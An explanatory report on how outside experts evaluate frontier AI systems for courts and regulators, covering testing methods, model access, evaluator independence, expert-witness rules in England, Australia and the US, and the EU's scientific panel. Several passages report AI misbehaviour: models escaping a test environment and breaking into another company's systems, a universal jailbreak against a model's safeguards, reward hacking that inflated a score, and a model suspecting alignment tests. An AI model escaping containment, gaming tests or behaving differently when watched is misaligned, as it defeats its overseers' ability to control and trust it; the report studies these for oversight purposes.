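# Independent Expert Evaluation of AI Systems for Courts and Regulators

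## What courts and regulators ask independent experts about AI systems

In an independent expert evaluation of an AI system, a person or organisation (the evaluator) from outside the company that built the system (the developer) examines the system or the developer's safety practices. The evaluator reports to someone who has to act on the findings, such as a judge hearing a claim for damages or a regulator deciding whether the developer broke a rule. The systems are mostly frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Courts have long called on outside experts in fields such as medicine and engineering, and the old worry that experts favour whoever hired them applies to AI too. The developer also usually controls what the evaluator gets to see.

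### Why judges and regulators need outside help

Even an AI model's developer can learn little about what it will do by reading its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. People therefore have to test the model and interpret the results. A model that scores well on questions about pathogens may be able to help somebody build a weapon, or it may only know a lot of microbiology. Deciding which is true takes knowledge of both biology and test design.

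Developers hold most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers use some systems only in their own research and never release them to the public. When they give outsiders more access, it is usually under individually negotiated contracts whose terms few people read. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the outsiders' work.

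A model's performance also depends on its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software around it) and on its budget of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Two honest experts who chose different budgets would therefore give a court different answers about the same model. OpenAI has a stake in how others test its products, but a government body made the measurement.

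### Four questions for the expert

A regulator may ask what a system can do, such as whether a new model could give useful help to someone planning a biological attack. Evaluators answer such questions by testing the model, often before its release.

After an accident, courts and regulators ask experts what caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from two nonprofits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and that they gave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents because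 the incident was so large. An expert trying to determine whether a weak barrier, poor monitoring or a badly trained model was the cause would want to examine all of that evidence directly.

How well a model's safeguards work is a separate question from what the model can do without them. The AI Security Institute's specialists tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that bypassed them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

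Experts may also have to say whether the developer met a standard. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to have a third party audit their compliance with it every year. An auditor might check whether a company ran the tests it had promised to complete before a release. This work relies more on records and interviews than on model testing. In a negligence case, an expert can describe what careful developers do, while the court decides whether the defendant fell short.

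Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. A model may have a dangerous capability that its safeguards prevent people from using, and a successful jailbreak does not prove that the developer broke any rule.

### Who appoints the expert

Frontier developers now appear as defendants, as OpenAI does in California's suit against it, and experts can reach such disputes by several routes. In outline, and with variations between countries, the arrangements are these:

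| Role | Who selects | Who instructs | Who pays | Owes its duty to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party-appointed expert | One side of the lawsuit | That side's lawyers | That side | The court in principle, though legal systems differ in how firmly they put this above the client |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, sometimes from names that the parties suggest | The judge | Usually the parties | The court |
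| Regulator's expert | The regulator | The regulator | Usually the regulator | The regulator |
| Evaluator engaged by the developer | The developer | The developer, by contract | The developer, or the evaluator from other funds | The developer under the contract; the public only as far as a law or the evaluator's own rules provide |

Most existing evidence about frontier models comes from developers and the evaluators they engage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, said in August 2025 that developers bring in outside assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful. These assessors may check the developer's own tests or run tests of their own design. They may also add expertise that the developer's team lacks, which the Forum says typically doesn't involve examining the internal assessment. These kinds of work are all called third-party assessment, so a judge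 who sees the term in a company document should ask which kind it refers to.

### How an evaluator tests a model

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out the steps of an evaluation in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), on behalf of its ten members (nine countries and the European Union). Before running any tests, evaluators should write down why they are testing and precisely define the ability they want to measure, because the definition limits what they can later claim. For example, "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to test, while "scientific intelligence" is too vague.

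Evaluators then choose tasks. Many use existing benchmarks, which are shared sets of test items, and need to check that the items are not so easy that every leading model does well and that they were not in the model's training data. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes other formats. In agent tasks, the model works through a long problem with software tools, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring real-world harm, but they take too long to run for every risk. The Institute drafted its methods and the outline of its report before it received the model, mainly for quality control under time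 pressure. This also helps a court, because an evaluator who has fixed the method in advance cannot pick one to suit the result.

Evaluators next try to draw out the most that the model can do, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, add tools, allow more computing time, train the model further or switch its safeguards off. Too little effort makes a model look less capable than it is, while tuning on the questions used for the final score makes it look more capable than it is. The International Network therefore suggests using two to five items for first experiments and roughly 70–80% for tuning, with 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It calls failure to keep these sets separate "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. A lawyer without technical training could ask an evaluator in cross-examination whether they were kept separate.

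Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second language model apply a marking scheme, and compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. They must also decide how to count repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try. Its average score is *p*, but if the evaluator allows *k* tries and counts any success, the expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 10%, allowing ten tries raises the expected score to about 65%. The 10% figure is relevant to a user who asks once, and the 65% figure to an attacker who can keep trying and recognise success.

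Evaluators read records of what the model did before trusting a score. METR's first result for GPT-5.4 implied that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). This makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

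The report should then give readers enough detail to judge the claim, though some details have to be left out. OpenAI recommends that the report name the exact system and harness, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. It also recommends describing a score as a lower bound if performance was still improving when testing stopped. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article that the AI Security Institute summarises, favours openness about a test's purpose and method while withholding hazardous material such as weapons data or working jailbreaks.

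The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret test results, which is what a judge most needs. The AI Security Institute thought the science was not mature enough for tests to certify a system as safe, and evaluators still express similar doubts. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the test's specific settings.

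### What a public interface leaves out

The easiest way to test a commercial model is through its API, the interface customers' software uses to send prompts and receive answers. An evaluator with only this access has to test the model through the developer's safety filters, which can hide what the model can do. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few results for reliable statistics.

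*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly deep levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, though the developer may also supply a version without safety training or show the model's written reasoning. Evaluators cannot test every possible prompt, so they can miss hidden behaviour. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and lets the evaluator train the model on chosen data. White-box access gives the evaluator the model's full internal workings and can reveal capabilities that prompting misses entirely. It also carries the greatest risk of leaking trade secrets, although developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having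 evaluators work on site.

Evaluators also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra but received four, NPR reported. It had to reduce the scope of its assessment.

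Even full access to a model reveals little about the company around it. Experts need logs, internal documents and interviews to find out whether staff read a monitoring system's warnings or who approved a release. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access much like an employee's, can examine these things. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to host such evaluators. Regulators may get similar access. The EU's AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed a draft rule under which those means would include model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a developer gives its own employees.

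How much an expert can vouch for depends on this access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. The next level requires months of direct evidence and should reveal cherry-picked test results and gaps between written policy and actual conduct, but it still depends on the company not actively deceiving its auditors. They loosely estimate that the lowest level costs $300,000–600,000 and the next $1 million or more. They regard audits that could rule out deception as very difficult or infeasible today. A court cannot comfortably assume that a defendant is acting in good faith, but it can order a party to hand over documents, which an evaluator working under a contract cannot do.

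### Three meanings of independence

Calling an expert independent may mean that the expert has no financial interest in the answer, is free to choose the methods, or is free to publish the findings. An expert can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

The first question is how evaluators are funded. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and works without funding for others, but never accepts payment that depends on the results. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

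An expert's freedom to choose methods depends partly on who controls the equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and communicate their findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure suppliers. It adds that evaluators need the practical means to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last. In twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the computers, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. The sample is small and the ratings are based on published documents, but the distinction is useful in court because an expert may design an excellent test that only the defendant has the computers and model access to run.

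Freedom to publish is the easiest of the three to overlook in litigation. Even when a party-appointed expert chooses the methods freely, the lawyers may be able to keep an unwelcome report out of the case and hire someone else. Evaluators that work for developers face a similar problem when the company can remove passages from a report. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information before publication but does not let them conceal poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

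## What courts require of expert witnesses

Courts in England, Australia and the United States let each side of a lawsuit choose and pay its own experts, but they guard against the resulting bias in different ways. English and Australian judges require experts to put their duty to the court ahead of the client's interests. American federal judges check whether an expert's method is sound enough for a jury to hear, and leave the other side's lawyers to challenge much of the rest. These rules apply to experts in general, including experts on AI.

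### The duty to the court

The best-known English statement of an expert's duties comes from a 1993 judgment about a ship. The Ikarian Reefer ran aground in 1985, caught fire and was lost to its owner, whose insurer refused to pay because it believed that people with an interest in the ship had arranged the loss. The law report in Estates Gazette's *National Justice Compania Naviera SA v Prudential Assurance Co Ltd 'Ikarian Reefer'* contains the list of duties that the trial judge, Mr Justice Cresswell, drew up. The Court of Appeal later reversed his decision on the insurance claim, but the list survived. In substance it runs:

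1. The evidence should be the expert's own independent work, and should look that way to others, whatever the needs of the lawsuit.
2. The expert gives the court unbiased help within their field and never argues the client's case.
3. The expert states the facts and assumptions behind the opinion and does not leave out material facts that count against it.
4. The expert makes clear when a question falls outside their expertise.
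5. An expert with too little data admits it and labels the opinion provisional.
6. An expert who has a change of mind on a material point after the sides exchange reports lets the other side know without delay.
7. Each side hands over the calculations, measurements and similar documents behind its expert's evidence when the reports are exchanged.

If an evaluator found that a model's safeguards withstood a day of attempts to bypass them but failed after a week, the evaluator would have to report both results. The duty to hand over measurements would naturally extend to test logs and scoring sheets.

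According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Ikarian Reefer*, today's English court rules follow this judgment. The central rule, 35.3 in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, puts the expert's duty to help the court above any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, wrote its *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) to accompany the rules. Its test of independence is whether the expert would give the same opinion if another party gave the same instructions. Honest experts can ask themselves this question, but a judge cannot apply the test directly because only one side hired the expert in any one case.

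Australian courts put the same idea into a code of conduct. Under the New South Wales code, which closely matches the Federal Court's, the expert has a "paramount duty" to assist the court impartially. The party engaging the expert must provide a copy of the code, and the court will normally refuse a report that doesn't include the expert's agreement to follow it. The American federal rules impose no equivalent duty. An expert there swears to tell the truth, like any witness, and the party offering the opinion must satisfy the judge that it is reliable.

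### Choosing and paying the expert

A party in an English court can ask anyone for advice, but it needs the judge's permission to use expert evidence. When applying, it must identify the field and the issues, estimate the cost and, where practicable, name the expert. The permission covers only that expert or that field. The Civil Justice Council also wants the parties to establish beforehand that the expert has no potential conflict of interest. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for early access to models should therefore disclose this reliance before taking a case for or against that developer.

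Requiring the court's permission to use expert evidence does little to stop expert shopping, in which a party consults several experts and presents only the most favourable one. For example, a developer could pay three laboratories to attack its safeguards and call only the one that failed to break them. Advice that a party does not intend to use in court is likely to remain confidential. English judges have a partial remedy, since the Court of Appeal held in *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011) that a judge may let a party change experts on condition that it discloses the first expert's report. American parties get more protection if they consult an expert and decide not to call them. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, the other side can usually find out what that expert knows or thinks only in exceptional circumstances.

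The English rules are designed to avoid contests between opposing experts where possible. If two or more parties want expert evidence on the same issue, the judge may order them to share a single joint expert. If they cannot agree on whom to appoint, the judge may pick from a list they supply or direct another way of choosing. Each party may instruct the expert but must send the others a copy of its instructions. The expert may not attend a meeting with only one side unless all the parties agree in writing or the court directs it. The parties are jointly and severally liable for the fee, so the expert can claim all of it from any of them.

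Joint experts are the norm in small and simple English claims, but few disputes over frontier models will be small and simple. The factors for choosing between joint and separate experts in the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*, which supplements the rules, include whether separate experts would be proportionate to the amount in dispute, and whether the issue belongs to a settled area of knowledge or is likely to produce a range of opinion. Good experts disagree on questions such as whether a model's tests reveal how it will behave in use, and using a single expert could hide that disagreement from the judge. The case for sharing an expert is stronger for narrower work, such as extracting logs or running an agreed set of prompts. The Civil Justice Council recommends considering a joint expert for early tests and inspections that are unlikely to be contentious, and the judge can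 give directions about any experiments the joint expert wants to carry out.

US federal judges can appoint their own experts under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, though surveys suggest they rarely do. The judge may ask the parties for names and must explain the expert's duties in writing or at a conference where the parties can take part. The expert reports any findings to the parties, each of which may question the expert before trial and cross-examine at trial. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets. They can still call their own experts. California's Evidence Code section 730 gives state judges a similar power to appoint an expert to investigate, report and testify. Section 722 allows the jury to be told that the court appointed the expert, which could lead jurors to trust that expert more than the evidence warrants.

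English judges can also sit with an assessor, a specialist who helps them understand the subject and may write a report that the parties see. An assessor could explain elicitation or sampling error to a judge unfamiliar with them. But the parties cannot question an assessor, so assessors are better suited to providing background knowledge than to addressing a disputed test result.

All three countries distrust expert fees that depend on the result. The Civil Justice Council strongly discourages payment contingent on the outcome of the case or the nature of the evidence, and quotes the Court of Appeal's view in *Factortame (No 8)* that a court would consent to it only in "a rare case indeed". In New South Wales, the expert must disclose in the report any fee that depends on the outcome. In the United States, the restriction applies to lawyers. Most states treat contingent payment of an expert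 as improper, and California's professional conduct rules forbid lawyers to pay any witness based on their testimony or who wins.

Ordinary fees are legal everywhere, but disclosure rules differ. A hired expert in an American federal case must state in the report what they will be paid for the study and testimony, and list the cases in which they testified over the previous four years. In California, section 722 lets the other side ask about the expert's pay as relevant to credibility. The English practice direction does not require the report to state the fee, although the court sees a cost estimate when it gives permission for expert evidence. None of these rules is aimed at the wider commercial relationship. An evaluator might charge a developer little for the case and hope for several years of testing contracts in return.

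A party's own employee may be the person who understands the system best, and neither English nor American law automatically disqualifies employees from testifying as experts. In *Field v Leeds City Council* (1999), the Court of Appeal accepted that a council could in principle call its own surveyor, provided that he had the expertise and understood his duty to the court. In the American federal courts, an employee has to write a full report only if their job regularly involves giving expert testimony. For other employees, the party's lawyers instead disclose the subject of the testimony and a summary of the facts and opinions. A developer's safety engineer would usually not have to write a report, even though the engineer may hold shares in the company and may have approved the release in dispute.

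### Writing the instructions

English law requires an expert's report to state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral, on which the expert based it. The Civil Justice Council counts everything the solicitors send as part of the instructions, and does not allow experts to leave out instructions given off the record. It also recommends that opposing experts work from the same factual material where practicable.

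American rules give lawyers more privacy. Since 2010, Rule 26 has protected drafts of the expert's report and most communications between the lawyers and an expert who has to write one. The other side can still ask about the expert's pay, the facts or data that the lawyers supplied and the expert considered, and the assumptions the lawyers supplied and the expert relied on. A lawyer's request to test only the public version of a model could be discoverable as an assumption, while a lawyer's remark that the first draft was "unhelpful" would normally be protected. The protection does not cover employees who do not have to write a report, so a developer that calls its own engineer as an expert may expose more of its lawyers' correspondence.

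The most common difficulty with an AI expert may be the question itself. Suppose a hospital sues a developer in England, alleging that criminals used its model to write the code that shut down the hospital's computers. The developer's lawyers want to know whether the model "is safe". No test can answer that, because the word covers every possible user and every possible harm, and it includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which in this case belongs to the court. The expert has to narrow it down in steps:

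- which version of the model, with which safeguards, on what date;
- what kind of harm, here working code for breaking into or disabling a computer network;
- which users, with what skill, tools, time and number of attempts;
- what result would count as a failure, and who decides.

An evaluator can measure how often the released version gave working attack code to a moderately skilled user with an ordinary account and up to ten attempts per request. The judge can then decide whether a careful developer would have released a model with that failure rate.

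An instruction that complies with the English rules might read as follows (the facts are invented):

> We instruct you as an expert witness for the defendant. Your duty to the court overrides any duty to us or to our client. Please report how often version 4.2, with the safeguards in public use on 3 March 2026, produced working code for the types of attack listed in Schedule A. Assume that the user had an ordinary paid account, and tell us if the evidence makes you doubt this. We enclose the statements of case, the relevant logs, the claimant's expert report and all of the developer's tests on this subject, including those the model failed. You may choose your methods. If the access we provide is not enough for a firm conclusion, please say so in your report. We will pay your hourly rate whatever you conclude.

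A defective one might read:

> Please confirm that the model was safe on release and that the hospital's poor security caused its loss. We enclose the company's summary of its test results. We will discuss the April jailbreak by telephone, so please do not mention it in the report. Your fee is £30,000, with a further £20,000 if the claim fails.

In the defective letter, the lawyers dictate the answer and never define "safe". They ask an expert on language models about hospital security, which may lie outside the expert's field, and supply the company's summary instead of the underlying tests. Keeping quiet about the jailbreak, as they request, would mean omitting a material fact and hiding an instruction. The bonus is a contingent fee, and the expert should refuse it along with the other terms. If the lawyers persist, the expert may withdraw after discussing the conflict with them and considering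 whether to ask the court for directions.

Good instructions cannot give an expert access that the client does not have. In the same case, the hospital's expert would have no logs and no unreleased versions of the model. Under rule 35.9, if one party has information that is not reasonably available to the other, a judge may order that party to write it down and hand it over. The document must give enough detail of the underlying tests and assumptions for the other side to interpret the information properly. Experts who lack information may also ask the judge for directions, after giving notice to the parties. But a document under rule 35.9 is still the developer's own account, and an expert who wants to test the model directly would need some other order or the developer's agreement.

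### What the report must contain

In English courts, an expert must address the report to the court and sign a statement of truth, and can face contempt proceedings for signing without honestly believing it. The report must give the expert's qualifications and sources, and separate facts within the expert's own knowledge from other facts. It must also identify who carried out each test, give their qualifications, and disclose whether the expert supervised the work. This matters for AI evaluations because contractors may run the prompts and a language model may mark the answers.

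Where opinions differ, the expert must summarise the range and give reasons for their own view. If no published source sets out the range, the Civil Justice Council lets experts give their own estimate of what others would conclude, as long as they explain its basis. That will often be necessary in a field with few settled standards. When the parties dispute a material fact, the expert should normally give a separate opinion on each version. For example, if the parties disagree about whether attackers made ten attempts or ten thousand, the report should give a result for each number and leave the choice to the judge.

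Lawyers may comment on an expert's draft report and ask for changes that make it clearer, more accurate or more complete, but they may not ask for changes that distort the expert's opinion. This limit is hard to enforce in practice, because drafts usually stay confidential in England too.

The Australian code also guards against selective work by requiring experts to declare that they have made all the inquiries they believe desirable and appropriate, except any identified in the report, and that they have not knowingly withheld anything they regard as significant. An evaluator with four days of access could sign this declaration only after listing the tests they had no time to run.

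Experts have also begun to use AI to write their reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI Use* (2026) describes a Family Court case, *Cornwall Council v M and F*, in which a social worker used an AI assistant to generate an entire report from her notes. Two of her reports still contained the assistant's comments on its own drafting, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She maintained that the conclusions were hers, but the judge could place no significant weight on her evidence, partly because it also lacked rigour. In *Abbott v MOD*, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results. The firm notes that the judge did not analyse the point in detail.

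On 29 October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended new rules under which experts would declare any use of AI that generated or influenced the substance of their report, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). Witnesses of fact would instead certify that AI had done neither. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that a witness of fact should give evidence in their own words, whereas an expert may use tools as long as the other side can examine and test the work. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) records that New South Wales has gone further, with a practice note that restricts the use of AI to prepare expert reports.

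### Getting past the judge

In American federal courts, a well-written report may never reach the jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families alleged that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court used the case to replace an older test, which asked only whether scientists generally accepted a method, with a broader inquiry by the judge. It suggested five factors:

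- whether anyone can test the theory or method, and has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people carry it out;
- whether the relevant specialists generally accept it.

The list is flexible, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Court extended the judge's role to experts who are not scientists. AI evaluations fit some factors better than others. Another laboratory can often repeat a benchmark, and a careful evaluator can measure how often an automated marker disagrees with human markers. But peer review is slower than the release of new models, and the result of a manual attack on a model's safeguards depends heavily on the attacker's skill.

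Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which rulemakers tightened in December 2023, sets the test for expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the facts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them first.

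The earlier wording of the last condition required the expert to have applied the method reliably. The new wording also directs attention to the expert's final opinion, which makes it harder to run a sound test and then claim too much from it. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get attack code from a model, using a random sample of the relevant requests, and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1% for requests of that kind, but cannot conclude from the test that the model never fails. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 such requests would still produce about 1,000 failures, and attackers who used a different technique might succeed far more often.

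California's state courts apply their own law. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants sued the university over a failed clinical trial. The company's expert estimated its lost profits by comparing it with the leaders of the world market, reasoning that innovation drove their success, and some of his estimates exceeded a billion dollars. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony. California judges must exclude expert opinions that rest on material an expert could not reasonably rely on, on reasons the material does not support, or on speculation. They may not choose between two reasonable opinions because one is more persuasive. An expert who used a chatbot's score on a biology exam to estimate how many deaths the chatbot would cause would face the same objection as Sargon's expert.

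English judges have less need for a separate admissibility test because they decide almost all civil cases without a jury. They can restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires and give little weight to a weak report.

### When the evidence comes from a machine

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI output to reach an opinion. An evaluator who used a language model to mark 10,000 answers would have to show that the marking was reliable. American rulemakers worry about the gap left when a party offers AI output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who ran the system but does not know how it works.

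Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability conditions of Rule 702 to machine-generated output, but only when that output amounts to expert testimony. A transcript showing that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice would probably fall outside the rule, since the party would be using it to prove that the chatbot gave the advice, not that the advice was correct. The rule would cover a machine's conclusion that one model's safeguards were weaker than another's.

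The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule, and the public had until February 2026 to comment, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Justice Department cast the only opposing vote. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department later sent a 13-page letter arguing that existing rules were enough. The American Association for Justice feared that the draft would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and other critics expected the cost of technical experts to hurt poorer litigants. Supporters, including the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

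The committee's May 2026 redraft of the rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, unless other proof, such as convincing validation tests, was enough. It would also require notice to the other side. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether those bodies and the opposing party have real access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output unless an expert can show, through validation studies or similar evidence, that the error rate is low.

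Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. The committee held back the redraft for technology experts to examine in the autumn, and the committee it reports to took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The note's questions about independent evaluation and access have no authority, but a judge applying Rule 702 could reasonably ask them.

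### Questioning the expert

English courts try to settle as much as they can before anyone testifies. Normally, a party may put written questions to the other side's expert only once, within 28 days, and only to clarify the report. The answers become part of the evidence. The judge may order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of where they agree and why they disagree. Lawyers must not tell an expert to avoid agreement. If two evaluators agreed that their results differed only because they used different token budgets, the judge could focus on which budget was closer to real use.

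The experts may then testify together. Australian courts developed this practice, which lawyers there call concurrent evidence or the "hot tub". English judges have had an express power to order it since April 2013. In the English version, the judge takes the disputed issues one at a time and asks each expert for a view. The judge may then invite the experts to comment on each other's answers and question each other directly. The lawyers then ask their own questions, and the judge may finish by summarising the two positions and asking the experts to correct the summary. Experts immediately notice weak technical answers that a lawyer might miss, but a confident speaker can dominate a more careful one. An American federal judge could arrange something similar under the general power to control how witnesses testify, but no federal rule sets out the procedure.

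American lawyers therefore have more to do in cross-examination. They can usually question the opposing expert under oath for up to seven hours before trial, and then again in front of the jury. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected lawyers to challenge shaky but admissible opinions through cross-examination and opposing evidence. Lawyers routinely ask about pay and past testimony, and an expert who has worked only for developers can expect questions about that.

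An English barrister has less room to question an expert about influence. The expert's instructions appear in the report, but the other side may cross-examine on them only if the party that gave them consents or the judge permits it. To give permission, the judge needs reasonable grounds to think that the expert's account of the instructions is inaccurate or incomplete. The English system therefore relies on the expert's honesty about the instructions, while the American system relies on a lawyer's skill in exposing bias without seeing most of the correspondence. Neither system works well if the cross-examiner does not know what to ask. For example, a lawyer whose own expert has never had access to the model may not realise that the opposing evaluator left out an obvious test.

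### If the expert gets it wrong

An English judge can exclude the evidence of an expert who breaks the rules, cut the expert's fee, or order the party that instructed the expert to pay costs. An expert who misleads the court can be fined or imprisoned for contempt, and may also be disciplined by their professional body. Since 2011, clients have also been able to sue their own experts.

That change came in the UK Supreme Court's *Jones (Appellant) v Kaney (Respondent)* (2011), a case brought by a man who had been hit by a car. He had hired a clinical psychologist, who reported that he had post-traumatic stress disorder. After discussions with the other side's expert, she signed a joint statement agreeing that he did not have the disorder and recording that she had found him deceitful. He settled for much less and sued her, claiming that she had prepared the statement negligently. The justices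 voted five to two to abolish experts' immunity from such claims, though experts kept their protection from defamation suits.

The immunity had existed partly because an expert who feared a lawsuit might be unwilling to give evidence against the client's interest. The majority saw no conflict between serving the client with reasonable skill and serving the court, and noted that barristers had continued to perform their duties as before when they lost a similar immunity. Lady Justice Carr said in a later case, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *The expert*, that an expert who fully respects the duty of independence also gives the client the best possible service. The two dissenting justices worried about worthless claims from disappointed litigants and wanted Parliament to decide.

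Only the client can bring this kind of claim, and a client has little reason to sue over an opinion that was too favourable. The threat of a claim may make an AI evaluator more careful about conceding a point in a joint statement. An evaluator who helps a developer win by exaggerating its safeguards has more to fear from the judge's own powers, but the judge can use them only if somebody notices the exaggeration.

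## What AI laws require of regulators' experts and outside auditors

AI laws mostly concern the stage before a court case, when a regulator wants to know whether a model is dangerous or a developer has to show that it is following the rules. They differ on who chooses and pays the outside expert. In the European Union, the regulator recruits and pays a panel. Illinois and California let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and rely on conflict-of-interest rules to keep the auditor honest.

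### The EU's scientific panel

*Article 68* of the EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce the Act. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on how to test models and which ones pose a "systemic risk" (broadly, a danger large enough to affect the whole EU). National authorities can also ask for its help. Members may not take instructions from anyone in this work.

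The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel of independent experts. After a public call, the Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a full panel of 60 on 1 June. Most members work at universities, according to the Commission's list. In October, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models.

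The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to a task the AI Office has requested. Members who act on their own initiative, for example to warn about a model, can claim travel expenses but apparently no fee.

During their term, panel members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one "which could affect" their independence. The ban covers every company that develops and markets AI, including those the panel is not examining, but people could disagree about which contracts it rules out. The rule does not mention past jobs, shareholdings, or contracts held by a member's employer. Members must instead declare any interest that people could reasonably see as compromising them, including the circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

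The omission of employers' contracts matters in practice. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed some of the panel's current members as affiliated with Apollo Research and METR, which both test models in cooperation with developers. The panel's Commission-run secretariat has to decide whether such ties disqualify a member from a particular task. A judge who receives a panel opinion can at least look up its authors' declarations.

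A member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a developer, but only with the support of a third of the panel (20 of 60 members). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, only the task's leader and two contributors may see the material, and only for a limited time.

The panel's strongest power is to issue, by majority vote of its members, a "qualified alert", which formally warns the AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to demand information, evaluate the model or take other measures, and it may close the alert without doing any of these. The panel cannot open an investigation itself.

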